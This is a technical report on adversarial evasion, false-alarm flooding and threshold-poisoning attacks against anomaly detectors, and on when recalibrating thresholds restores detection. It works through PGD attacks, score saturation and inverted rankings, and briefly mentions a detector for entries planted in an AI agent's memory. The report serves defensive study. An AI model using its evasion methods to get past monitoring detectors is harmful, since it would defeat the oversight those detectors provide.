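# Adversarial attacks on anomaly detectors, and when resetting the threshold restores detection

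## Anomaly scores, thresholds and the attacks on them

An anomaly detector is a program that picks out inputs unlike the ones it normally receives. Banks use detectors on card payments, factories use them on machine readings, and network operators use them on traffic. The detector gives each input a number, called the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In this report, a higher score always means a more unusual input.

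An attacker can interfere with the scores or with the data used to set the threshold. The easiest response is threshold recalibration, which means choosing a new threshold and leaving the scores as they are. Whether this helps depends mostly on whether anomalies still tend to score higher than normal inputs after the attack.

### Scores learned from normal data

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Labelled anomalies are scarce, and the ones a company has on file may look nothing like the next one. So the usual approach is to model normal data and treat departures from the model as suspicious. (In practice "normal" means "mostly normal". As Ruff and colleagues point out, it is rare to have training data that somebody has confidently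 labelled normal throughout.)

One such model is the autoencoder, a neural network that typically squeezes an input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal inputs alone, it rebuilds similar inputs well and strange ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, for instance the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and its rebuilt version x̂. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, work with an autoencoder for networks of smart-home devices. It takes 235 consecutive packets, writes each one as a row of 235 bits covering its timing, addresses, ports and length, and treats the resulting square as a picture. Ordinary traffic from a camera or a speaker should come back with small errors, and a port scan with larger ones. (Their formula puts a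 minus sign in front of the error, so in their paper a high score means benign.)

A nearest-neighbour detector needs no training. It stores the normal examples and scores a new input by its distance to the closest one. Suppose the examples are temperature and pressure readings from a pump, put on a common scale so that neither dominates the distance. A new reading 0.1 away from its nearest stored neighbour scores 0.1, and one whose nearest neighbour is 3 away scores 3.

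An isolation forest cuts the data at random and counts the cuts needed to isolate each point. If the training readings are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, a random first cut between 10 and 20 has a 70% chance of falling above 13, which isolates the 20 immediately. Isolating the 11 always takes at least two cuts. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, describes the score as the distance from the root of the tree, which is this count of cuts. Anomalies have low counts, so the usual formula, 2^(−h/c), gives them high scores. Here h is the point's average count over many random trees, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. Scores near 1 are suspicious and scores well below 0.5 are ordinary.

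New readings of 30 and 3,000 would both follow the same branches as the 20 did, because every cut fell between 10 and 20, so they get exactly the same score. This is a small case of score saturation, in which many inputs share the highest (or lowest) score a detector gives and no threshold can separate them.

### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. A reconstruction error of 0.3 is meaningful only in comparison with the errors that normal inputs produce. The standard way to set a threshold is to hold some normal data back from training, score it and choose a percentile of those scores. If 10,000 held-out scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 9,900th marks the 99th percentile. A threshold there should flag about 1% of future normal inputs, provided they resemble the held-out ones.

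Setting the threshold on held-out data matters because a network tends to reconstruct its training examples a little better than new ones. PANDA, the attack framework from which Bunzel and Siwakoti took their autoencoder, sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on the benign training data. This threshold will probably be too low and flag more than the intended 5% of new benign data.

Instead of using a percentile, a threshold can also be set by how many alerts people can investigate. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a fraud team that can handle only k alerts a day, where the sensible rule is to send it the k highest scores. Either way, the threshold needs careful tuning. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a review of methods for reducing false alarms, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) warn that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a huge number of false alarms or routinely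 miss serious attacks.

### Error rates, and why rare anomalies make them expensive

Suppose a detector sees 10,000 normal inputs and 100 anomalies. The rates below come from an example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 99 (true positives, TP) | 1 (false negative, FN) | 100 |
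| Normal inputs | 100 (false positives, FP) | 9,900 (true negatives, TN) | 10,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN), here 99%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags, FP/(FP + TN), here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, TP/(TP + FP), here 99/199, or just under half. *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluation in industrial intrusion detection, gives these standard formulas.

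Unlike all of those numbers, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change when the threshold moves, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. If two anomalies score 7 and 3, and three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 however rare the anomalies are, which makes AUROC easy to compare across datasets. But Ruff and colleagues caution that it can look far too good when anomalies are very rare. For example, the detector in the table would have an excellent AUROC even though half its alarms would be false.

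One anomaly per hundred normal inputs is generous, too. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. The share of intrusive records, π, is then 20 in a million. Bayes' theorem gives the precision:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

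With a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Precision falls only to about 58% if the TPR drops to 70%, but it is far more sensitive to the FPR. Even with a perfect TPR, precision is around 2% at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and 0.2% at an FPR of 1 in 100. If the records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten, the latter means roughly a thousand false alarms a day for two real ones.

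*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Setting a threshold by percentile to reach 1 in 100,000 also takes a lot of data, because 10,000 held-out inputs contain on average only 0.1 inputs that extreme.

### What attackers want, when they act and what they know

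A false-alarm attack makes normal inputs score as anomalous. One reason to mount one is that people start to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer to do this if half the alarms were false, and cited old burglars' advice to try the alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. The more familiar attack is evasion, in which the attacker makes an anomaly score as normal.

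Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, measured both false alarms and missed attacks on messages from a car's internal network. They altered each of a message's eight data bytes by at most 1 or 5 units (a byte runs from 0 to 255) and counted how many altered benign messages the detector flagged and how many altered malicious ones it let through. The false-alarm rate on altered messages never rose above 1.8%. Evasion succeeded much more often. In a scenario where the malicious messages switch off the reverse lights, one model, a random forest, missed 44% of the original messages and 99.7% of the altered ones.

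False alarms were hard to cause in this study, but they are probably easier to cause in a detector trained only on normal data, which reacts to anything unusual. The five models in the study were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so a benign message had to start looking like one of those attacks to trigger them.

The term "availability attack" has more than one meaning. Some security researchers use it for false-alarm attacks, because they block legitimate inputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for attacks that stop other people from getting timely access to a system. NIST classes evasion under integrity violations.

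Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attack at the time of use changes the inputs but not the detector or its threshold. PANDA, for example, alters the gaps between malicious packets but not their addresses, ports or lengths. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker plants or modifies examples in the data used for fitting. Poisoning the training set changes the scores, while poisoning the held-out set moves only the threshold. Many deployed systems keep learning from live traffic, so an attacker can do both just by sending inputs. Axelsson already listed this as a weakness of anomaly detection in 2000, noting that an intruder could gradually teach the system to treat the intrusion as normal.

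In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the score responds to a small change in each part of the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which PANDA adapts, takes a single step using the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within a fixed perturbation budget. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold for either method, because they can push the score as far as the budget allows.

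At the other extreme, the attacker can only send queries. NIST divides these attacks into score-based ones, in which the system returns its numerical output, and decision-based ones, in which the attacker learns only the verdict (for a detector, alarm or no alarm). Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against ordinary classifiers.

Most realistic attackers have partial knowledge of the detector. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), the attacker knows which sensors the detector treats as connected and alters only those sensors' readings. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume an attacker who knows the type of model and its input features. This attacker collects some benign traffic, trains a substitute detector and attacks the substitute, hoping the attack will also work on the real detector.

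An attacker who knows the model may still be unable to control its input. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved their altered traffic as ordinary packet files and read it back in, the packets' scores returned almost to their original values. Real timestamps come in whole microseconds and have to move forwards, and these constraints undid much of the attack.

An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in place, including the rule for resetting the threshold. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two extra detectors to catch PANDA-style traffic, and the better one caught 99.7% of it with 2 false alarms in 39,058 clean samples. But they assumed the attacker didn't know about these detectors, and they say that an attacker who optimised against the detectors could do better.

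### Four things that go by the name of recalibration

Papers use "recalibration" for several procedures, and an attack that makes one fail may not affect another. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A detector's threshold is 4, the 99th percentile of its scores on clean normal data. A false-alarm attack then adds 2 points to the score of every normal input. Real anomalies score about 10.

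The most conservative procedure is to collect fresh normal data that the attacker has not touched and compute the percentile again. In the invented example, the threshold is again 4 and the false alarms continue. This kind of refit is meant for when normal behavior has changed. Bunzel and Siwakoti set their thresholds on a single dataset and expect that they would need recalibrating on networks with more varied traffic.

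Refitting the threshold on recent unlabelled data means setting it to the 99th percentile of last week's scores. If almost all of last week's inputs were normal, the new threshold is about 6 and the false alarm rate drops back to 1%. But this rule flags 1% of the week's inputs whatever they are, so if 3% were malicious, it catches at most a third of the malicious ones.

A researcher can refit the threshold on attacked data with correct labels, which a defender usually can't do. This gives the oracle threshold, the best one available by some stated criterion, such as the highest TPR with an FPR of at most 1%. In the invented case, any threshold between 6 and 10 meets the criterion. Arp and colleagues warn against reporting results from thresholds tuned on test data, because the same operating point can be hard to find in real traffic. The oracle is still very useful as an upper bound, because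 if it fails the criterion, every other threshold does too.

Some systems update their threshold automatically and continuously, for example from the most recent 10,000 scores, which lets an attacker influence it. Zohrevand and Glässer sketch an attack that first feeds the system inputs that stay inside the accepted range but are far enough from the usual ones to shift the threshold. The attacker sends the real attack once the threshold has shifted enough to accept it.

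Probability calibration, which is different from recalibrating the threshold, converts scores into probabilities, so that about 80% of the inputs marked "80% likely to be an anomaly" are anomalies. If the conversion is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC. A threshold of 4 on the old scale then has an exact equivalent on the new scale that flags the same inputs.

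Unlike any of these, retraining changes the scores. The old threshold was set for the old scores, so a retrained detector also needs a new threshold. An experiment that changes both the detector and the threshold at once leaves it unclear which change helped.

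## What moving a threshold can and cannot repair

A threshold divides inputs into those that score above it and those that don't. Moving it changes only where the division falls, so a defender who doesn't change the scores can do no better than the best division of the attacked scores. How well that division separates anomalies from normal inputs depends on how the attack changed the order of the scores.

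### A common shift

Suppose an attack turns every score s into g(s), where g is strictly increasing, so the scores keep their order. The attack might add 2 to every score, or double them all. The old detector raised an alarm when s was above t. After the attack, g(s) is above g(t) for exactly the same inputs, so a threshold of g(t) reproduces all its old decisions, including the mistakes. The TPR, FPR and precision return to their old values.

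The defender can reset the threshold without knowing g. Suppose t was the 9,900th of 10,000 sorted normal scores. The attack changes the value of that score but not its place in the list, so the 99th percentile of the attacked normal scores is g(t). If t was 4 and the attack doubles every score, the attacked sample gives a threshold of 8. A clean sample would give 4 again, which is far too low for the attacked scores.

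The argument holds for all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from high to low, and the AUROC is the area under it. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a short proof that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes neither the ROC curve nor the curve of precision against TPR.

Strictly increasing maps of the scores preserve AUROC, but other non-decreasing maps can change it by creating ties, according to *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a paper about estimating when a language model's reasoning will hold up. For example, capping scores at 1 never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can give the same score to inputs that used to have different ones.

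The function that changes the scores also has to be the same for every input. Suppose a detector monitors two factories. Normal scores at both run evenly from 0 to 3, and anomalies score 4. An attack adds 2 to every score at the second factory, so its normal inputs score from 2 to 5 and its anomalies score 6. Any single threshold that catches the first factory's anomalies now flags at least a third of the second factory's normal inputs. Separate thresholds of 3 for the first factory and 5 for the second still separate normal inputs from anomalies at both. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) proves more generally that applying a separate strictly increasing function to each group's scores leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged.

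Separate thresholds are useful only if the defender can tell the groups apart. This is easy when the groups are two factories, but it may be as hard as the original detection problem when they are inputs the attacker altered and inputs the attacker left alone.

A common function is sufficient for a full repair but not always necessary. In the earlier invented example, the attack added 2 points to normal inputs only, and raising the threshold from 4 to 6 still worked because the anomalies scored about 10. Raising the threshold would also work for any other addition below 6 points. An addition of 7 would put the 99th percentile of normal scores at 11, above the anomalies.

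### A limit on every threshold

When an attack does disturb the order, the usual measure of how much separation is left is the total variation distance (TV). Let P be the distribution of normal scores and Q the distribution of anomaly scores. For any set A of possible scores, P(A) is the share of normal inputs that score in A, and Q(A) is the share of anomalies that do. TV(P, Q) is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

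A threshold t flags the inputs whose scores fall in one particular set, namely all scores above t. For that set, Q(A) is the TPR and P(A) is the FPR. So at every threshold:

TPR − FPR = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to software that tries to recognise AI-written essays. Suppose the AI's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from that of the most similar student, and the university wants an FPR of at most 1% for every student. Then a detector that judges one essay at a time can catch at most 6% of the AI essays, however well it is built. The same limit applies to an anomaly detector if an attacker brings anomaly scores within a distance of 0.05 of normal ones.

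When scores fall into a few bins, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns. Here is an invented example in which an attack lowers the anomalies' scores:

| Score | Normal inputs | Anomalies before | Anomalies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle | 8% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 2% | 60% | 10% |

Before the attack, TV is (80 + 22 + 58)/2 = 80%. A threshold between the low and middle bins has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and this 80-point difference is the largest the inequality allows. After the attack, TV is (30 + 22 + 8)/2 = 30%, and the same threshold detects only 40% of anomalies. By the inequality, restoring a 90% TPR would require an FPR of at least 60%. The actual FPR would be 100%, because the next lower threshold flags every input.

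There is a matching limit on AUROC. If the TPR can never exceed the FPR by more than TV, the highest possible ROC curve starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1. The area under it gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance is 0.3, the AUROC can be at most 0.755. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case where the AUROC equals this limit, so a tighter limit would require more information than the total variation distance.

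These are limits on how well a detector can do, and a particular threshold may do much worse. TV accounts for every set of scores a detector could flag, including a narrow band in the middle of the range, but a threshold can only flag the scores above some point. A high TV therefore doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists, though a low TV rules one out.

The TV distance between scores can be smaller than the distance between the inputs, but never larger, because every set of scores corresponds to a set of inputs. A network might give a port scan and a video call the same score even though their packets look nothing alike. A different detector could separate them, but this situation is easy to mistake for one in which the inputs themselves are indistinguishable. Garland points out that if a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of both classes, the TV distance between the inputs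 is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2. Low accuracy proves little, since a better classifier might exist.

### Anomalies lowered into the normal range

Most evasion attacks aim to make anomalies score like normal inputs. Lowering the threshold can catch these anomalies, but it also flags the normal inputs that score as high or higher. If an anomaly now scores at the 60th percentile of normal inputs, catching it means flagging about 40% of normal inputs.

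The effect of moving the threshold is easy to calculate when scores follow Gaussian distributions. Suppose scores for normal inputs have mean μ₀, scores for anomalies have a higher mean μ₁, and both have standard deviation σ. The separation ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ is the number of standard deviations between the means. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses this model to study a detector of malicious entries that an attacker plants in an AI agent's long-term memory.

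If normal inputs and anomalies are equally common, the threshold with the fewest errors is the midpoint between the two means. The midpoint is ρ/2 standard deviations from each, so the same share of both groups ends up on the wrong side:

error at the best threshold = Φ(−ρ/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At a separation of 3, the error is Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. If an attacker reduces the separation to 0.5, it rises to Φ(−0.25), or about 40.1%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Other measures follow from the same model:

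| Separation ρ | Error at best threshold | TV | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.4% |

The last column is probably the most relevant to someone running a detector. After the attack, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, the detector catches about one anomaly in 30.

More calibration data doesn't change any of this. Gowda calls the error at the best threshold "irreducible at any calibration size", because it comes from the overlap of the two curves. Extra data can only help to place the threshold, and small misplacements cost very little anyway. With a separation of 3, a threshold that is a tenth of a standard deviation off the midpoint has an error of 6.8% instead of 6.7%. (Gowda's proof treats the extra error as proportional to the misplacement. That can't be right for small ones: near the midpoint, one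 error rate rises about as fast as the other falls, so the extra error grows with the square of the misplacement.)

The formula also overstates how well a defender can do, for two reasons. The midpoint depends on where the attacked anomalies score, so the defender can't locate it from normal data alone. Anomalies are also usually rare. With a separation of 0.5 and one anomaly per thousand normal inputs, the threshold that minimises total errors is about 14 standard deviations above the mean normal score, so the detector would flag almost nothing.

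A defender can sometimes restore separation by using more evidence for each decision. Averaging n independent scores from the same source shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √n, so averaging 36 scores raises a separation of 0.5 back to 3. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves more generally that even a small TV per observation allows reliable detection with on the order of 1/TV² independent observations. Averaging goes beyond recalibration because it changes the score, and it doesn't help against an attacker who needs to get only one anomaly through.

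### Saturation

False-alarm attacks can cause a different kind of damage. Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 to 1 and receives 10,000 normal inputs and 10 anomalies. One percent of the normal inputs score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rest score lower. All the anomalies score 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 100%.

An attacker now pushes a random 5% of the normal inputs to the maximum score of 1.0. That is 500 inputs, about five of which were above the threshold already. The other 95 original false alarms remain, making 595 in total, or an FPR of 5.95%. The defender can try other thresholds:

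| Threshold after the attack | False alarms | FPR | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 595 | 5.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Just below 0.9 | 500 | 5% | 10 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 |

Any threshold that stops the false alarms also misses every anomaly. The usual rule sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of recent normal scores, which here is 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the detector never raises an alarm.

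The AUROC is still 0.95, because each anomaly outscores the 9,500 normal inputs that the attacker left alone and scores below only the other 500. AUROC is the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and here the TPR is zero at every FPR below 5% and 100% from there on. So a team that can't handle an FPR above 1% has no usable threshold that catches any anomalies, despite the high AUROC.

The TV in this example is 1, the largest possible value, because all the anomalies score exactly 0.9 and no normal input does. The scores therefore still contain the information needed to separate anomalies from normal inputs. An alarm for scores between 0.8 and 0.95 would catch all 10 anomalies with only 95 false alarms. But this alarm uses a band instead of a threshold, and the attacker can easily defeat it by pushing the normal inputs to 0.9 instead of 1.0, or by making the real anomaly so blatant that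 it scores 1.0, above the band.

The anomalies themselves may also be at the ceiling. If the 10 anomalies and the 500 pushed inputs all score 1.0, each anomaly outscores 9,500 normal inputs and ties with 500, so the AUROC is 0.975. The defender can either flag every input at the ceiling, which catches all 10 anomalies but raises 500 false alarms, or flag nothing. Investigating a random fifth of the inputs at the ceiling would lower the FPR to 1% but find only two of the 10 anomalies on average.

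*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) shows that this all-or-nothing choice can arise without an attacker. The paper proposes a rule for keeping the number of alerts manageable across about 2,500 detectors on a computer network. The rule works well when scores vary smoothly. But in one of the paper's examples, the most unusual events all have the same score and make up a sixth of the data, so any threshold flags either none of the events or at least a sixth of them. Bridges and colleagues saw the same problem in real network data.

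A second score can break the ties. *B-CARE* (2026), a study of scores that predict a language model's labelling errors, did this on a COVID dataset to measure how much the ties had lowered the AUROC. The second score ordered only the tied items, and the AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.79. A defender could use the same method to improve detection, provided that the second score ranks anomalies above the flood.

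### Where saturation comes from

Some tied scores are only rounding errors. Many neural networks end with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any raw value z into a number between 0 and 1. Mathematically, the sigmoid is strictly increasing and never reaches 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit number format rounds 1 + e^(−z) to exactly 1 once z passes 24·ln 2, or about 16.64. Raw values of 17 and 40 therefore both give a score of 1. In the 64-bit format, the limit is 53·ln 2, or about 36.74.

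The repair is to set the threshold on z instead. The raw values are still in their original order, and the detector needs no retraining.

Rounding can also mislead people who evaluate detectors. TorchMetrics, a software library for measuring model performance, applies a sigmoid to scores outside the range from 0 to 1 before it computes AUROC. In a GitHub bug report, a user showed different raw values all turning into 1, which gave an AUROC of 0.5. Reconstruction errors can run into the hundreds, so a researcher who passed them to such a function might conclude that an attack had destroyed the ranking when it had only made the errors larger.

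These effects can be large. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) tested how well an image classifier's confidence predicts its mistakes. The confidence was the largest output of a softmax, a function that divides a total of 1 among the possible classes. For one model on a standard set of small photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.949 with 64-bit numbers to 0.859 with 32-bit and 0.693 with 16-bit. The researchers noticed the problem when they tried to save disk space by storing the raw values in 16 bits.

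Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, found that repairing tied scores can take very little extra computation. They ran search-ranking models in a 16-bit format and redid only the last scoring step in 32 bits. For one model with a sigmoid, this reduced the gap in a measure of ranking quality between the best and worst ways of breaking ties from 3.9 points (out of 100) to 0.16.

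With a softmax, the defender has to be more careful about which raw value to use. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a softmax output depends on the raw values for all the classes, so ranking inputs by just one raw value can give a different order from ranking them by the output. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which increase whenever the probability p does and have no upper limit. The defender has to calculate them from the raw values, because inputs whose stored p is exactly 1 can no longer be ranked against each other.

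Isolation forests have a different kind of ceiling, because none of their cuts fall outside the range of the training data. In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) trained a forest on points scattered around a wavy line. The average score rose quickly at the edge of a rectangle around the data and then stayed constant. They write that outside the rectangle, "all data points look the same to the standard Isolation Forest."

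The paper's version cuts the data at random angles. On the wavy line, this raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.924. Its scores levelled off much more slowly, but they still levelled off, because the training data resembles a single point from far enough away. Neither version has an unrounded score that the defender could go back to. Separating remote points requires a different score, such as the distance to the nearest normal example.

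One-class support vector machines also level off. They compare a new input x with stored normal examples u₁, u₂ and so on, and a popular version measures similarity with a radial kernel:

g(x) = Σ αⱼ · exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)

The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The anomaly score is b − g(x), where b is a constant. Far from all the examples, g(x) is close to 0, so every remote input scores about b. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) cites earlier findings that this kernel is the best choice for one-class support vector machines, so this ceiling on the score is likely to be common in practice. It also exists in newer detectors, such as the one in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026), which applies the same kernel to features from a neural network. That detector's score approaches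 a constant as the image's features move away from the stored ones.

On paper these remote scores still differ slightly, but the differences soon become too small for the computer to store. With a single stored example, γ = 1 and b = 0.5, a 32-bit score is exactly 0.5 for every input more than about 4.2 units away. With 64 bits the distance is about 6.2. A new threshold can't help beyond that point. But Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, suggest using −log g(x) as the measure of how anomalous an input is. It ranks inputs in the same order and keeps growing with distance. So a defender who has the stored examples can recover the order by calculating this score from the distances. (Conformal p-values, which come up later in connection with statistical guarantees, have a floor that causes similar ties.)

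Recovering the order of saturated scores defeats a flood only if the real anomalies score higher than the flooding inputs. An attacker who can push a normal input far enough from the training data to reach the maximum score may well be able to push it further out than the real anomalies, which will then score lower than the flood.

### An inverted ranking

An attack can also push anomalies' scores below those of most normal inputs, which drops the AUROC below 0.5. This is plausible when the attacker doesn't know the threshold and simply lowers the score as far as the budget allows. An autoencoder might then rebuild an altered port scan more accurately than any ordinary traffic. In the extreme case, where every anomaly scores below every normal input, any threshold low enough to catch an anomaly also flags every normal input.

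Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, because it reverses how each anomaly ranks against each normal input. This helps if the inversion affects nearly all anomalies and lasts, and if the defender has enough labelled examples of attacked anomalies to detect it. Reversing the sign can't overcome the TV limit, because Garland states that limit for the absolute difference between the two alarm rates.

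Reversing the detector's scores can make it miss anomalies that nobody has altered. Suppose an attacker alters 80 of 100 anomalies so that they score below all the normal inputs, while the other 20 are unaltered and score above all the normal inputs. The AUROC is 0.2. After the reversal, the detector can catch the 80 without a false alarm, but it ranks the other 20 as the most normal inputs. The attacker's simplest response is to stop altering anomalies, since unaltered ones now go undetected.

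Raising an alarm for both very low and very high scores is safer. With thresholds at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of normal scores, the FPR stays at 1% and the detector catches all 100 anomalies. It would also catch them all if 50 scored below every normal input and 50 scored above. The AUROC would then be exactly 0.5, the same as for random guessing, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

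An attacker who knows about the second threshold can stop lowering the score at a typical value, such as the median of normal scores, so that neither threshold catches the anomalies. This probably takes a smaller change to the input than pushing the score below the normal range.

### Which case a real attack produces

This analysis takes the attacked scores as given and doesn't predict them. When an attacker uses PGD to hide an anomaly, the anomaly's score might still be above the normal scores when the perturbation budget runs out, or it might end up among them or below them. The effect of a false-alarm attack is just as hard to predict. It could raise all normal scores by a similar amount, which a new threshold repairs if the anomalies score high enough, or it could give a small share of normal inputs the maximum score.

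Whether resetting the threshold restores detection depends largely on which inputs the attacker can reach. Changing the lighting in a factory affects every image from its cameras and might shift all their scores by about the same amount. Someone who controls 5% of a network's traffic can't do that, but they can produce a flood. An attacker might also move the threshold by corrupting the data used to set it, while the scores remain good.

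The type of score matters too. An isolation forest would give the same 500 extreme inputs tied scores, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector would rank them by distance. So a defender can't predict whether recalibration will work from the attack's name and budget alone. The defender has to attack the detector and then compare the scores of normal inputs and anomalies.

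## Experiments with attackers who know the detector's gradients

Most researchers who mount white-box attacks on detectors work on images. Ordinary detectors do extremely badly under these attacks. Several that give defective products higher anomaly scores than sound ones in 99% of comparisons get almost every comparison wrong after the attack, and resetting the threshold cannot fix that. Detectors trained on attacked images do much better under attack but worse on clean images.

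### How the attack works

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Image papers usually divide these values by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 units, a change that is hard to see.

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, write one step of PGD against a detector like this:

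xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + y · α · sign(∇S(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and S is the anomaly score. The gradient ∇S has one entry for each brightness value, and each entry's sign shows whether increasing that value would raise or lower the score. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α. For a normal image y is +1, so the score goes up, and for an anomaly y is −1, so the score goes down. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range to the nearest permitted value.

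Suppose one value in a normal image starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 1. If increasing this value raises the score, the attack moves the value to 101 in the first step and to 108 after eight steps. A ninth step would take it to 109, so the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value starts to come down. FGSM's single step equals the whole budget, so it would move the value straight to 108.

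Such small changes do a lot of damage because there are so many of them. If the score were a weighted sum of the brightness values, with weights wᵢ, an attacker with a budget of ε could change it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, because all 150,528 changes would move the score in the same direction. A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum only over short distances, so PGD takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

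### Almost every pair in the wrong order

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) attacked ten existing detectors and its own with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. One of the datasets was MVTec AD, a standard collection of over 5,000 photographs of fifteen kinds of objects and textures, such as bottles, screws and carpet. The training photographs show only items without defects, while some test photographs show defects such as scratches and dents. The table gives some of the results as AUROC in percent, where guessing would score 50.

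| Detector | Trained on attacked images | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | No | 99.1 | 3.9 |
| SimpleNet | No | 99.6 | 2.3 |
| ReContrast | No | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GeneralAD | No | 99.2 | 13.7 |
| ZARND | Yes | 71.6 | 11.0 |
| RODEO | Yes | 61.5 | 4.9 |
| PatchGuard | Yes | 88.1 | 71.1 |

The top three detectors work differently. PatchCore is a nearest-neighbour detector that compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images. SimpleNet trains a small network to tell normal image features from artificially disturbed ones, and ReContrast reconstructs features and scores the errors. None of these designs gave real protection, and the best result among the seven detectors with ordinary training was GeneralAD's 13.7.

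An AUROC this low settles the question about thresholds, because it takes all of them into account. Suppose some threshold has a TPR of t at an FPR of f. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the TPR, so the ROC curve stays at t or higher from f onwards, and the area under it is at least t·(1 − f). Therefore:

t ≤ AUROC / (1 − f)

For PatchCore, the best threshold with an FPR of 1% can catch at most about 4% of the defects. To catch 90% of them, it would have to flag at least 95% of the sound products. These limits apply even to the oracle threshold. (The published AUROC is an average over the fifteen kinds of product, and the limits hold on average too.)

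The low AUROCs also show that the attack inverted the ranking of images rather than saturating the scores. Saturation would have left most images tied and the AUROC near 50. PatchCore's AUROC of 3.9 means that at most 7.8% of pairs can be ties, and that the defective image scored strictly lower than the sound one in at least 92% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUROC to 96.1, but only until the attacker stopped altering images.

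An AUROC near 50 is harder to interpret, since ties, overlapping scores and a half-reversed ranking can all produce one.

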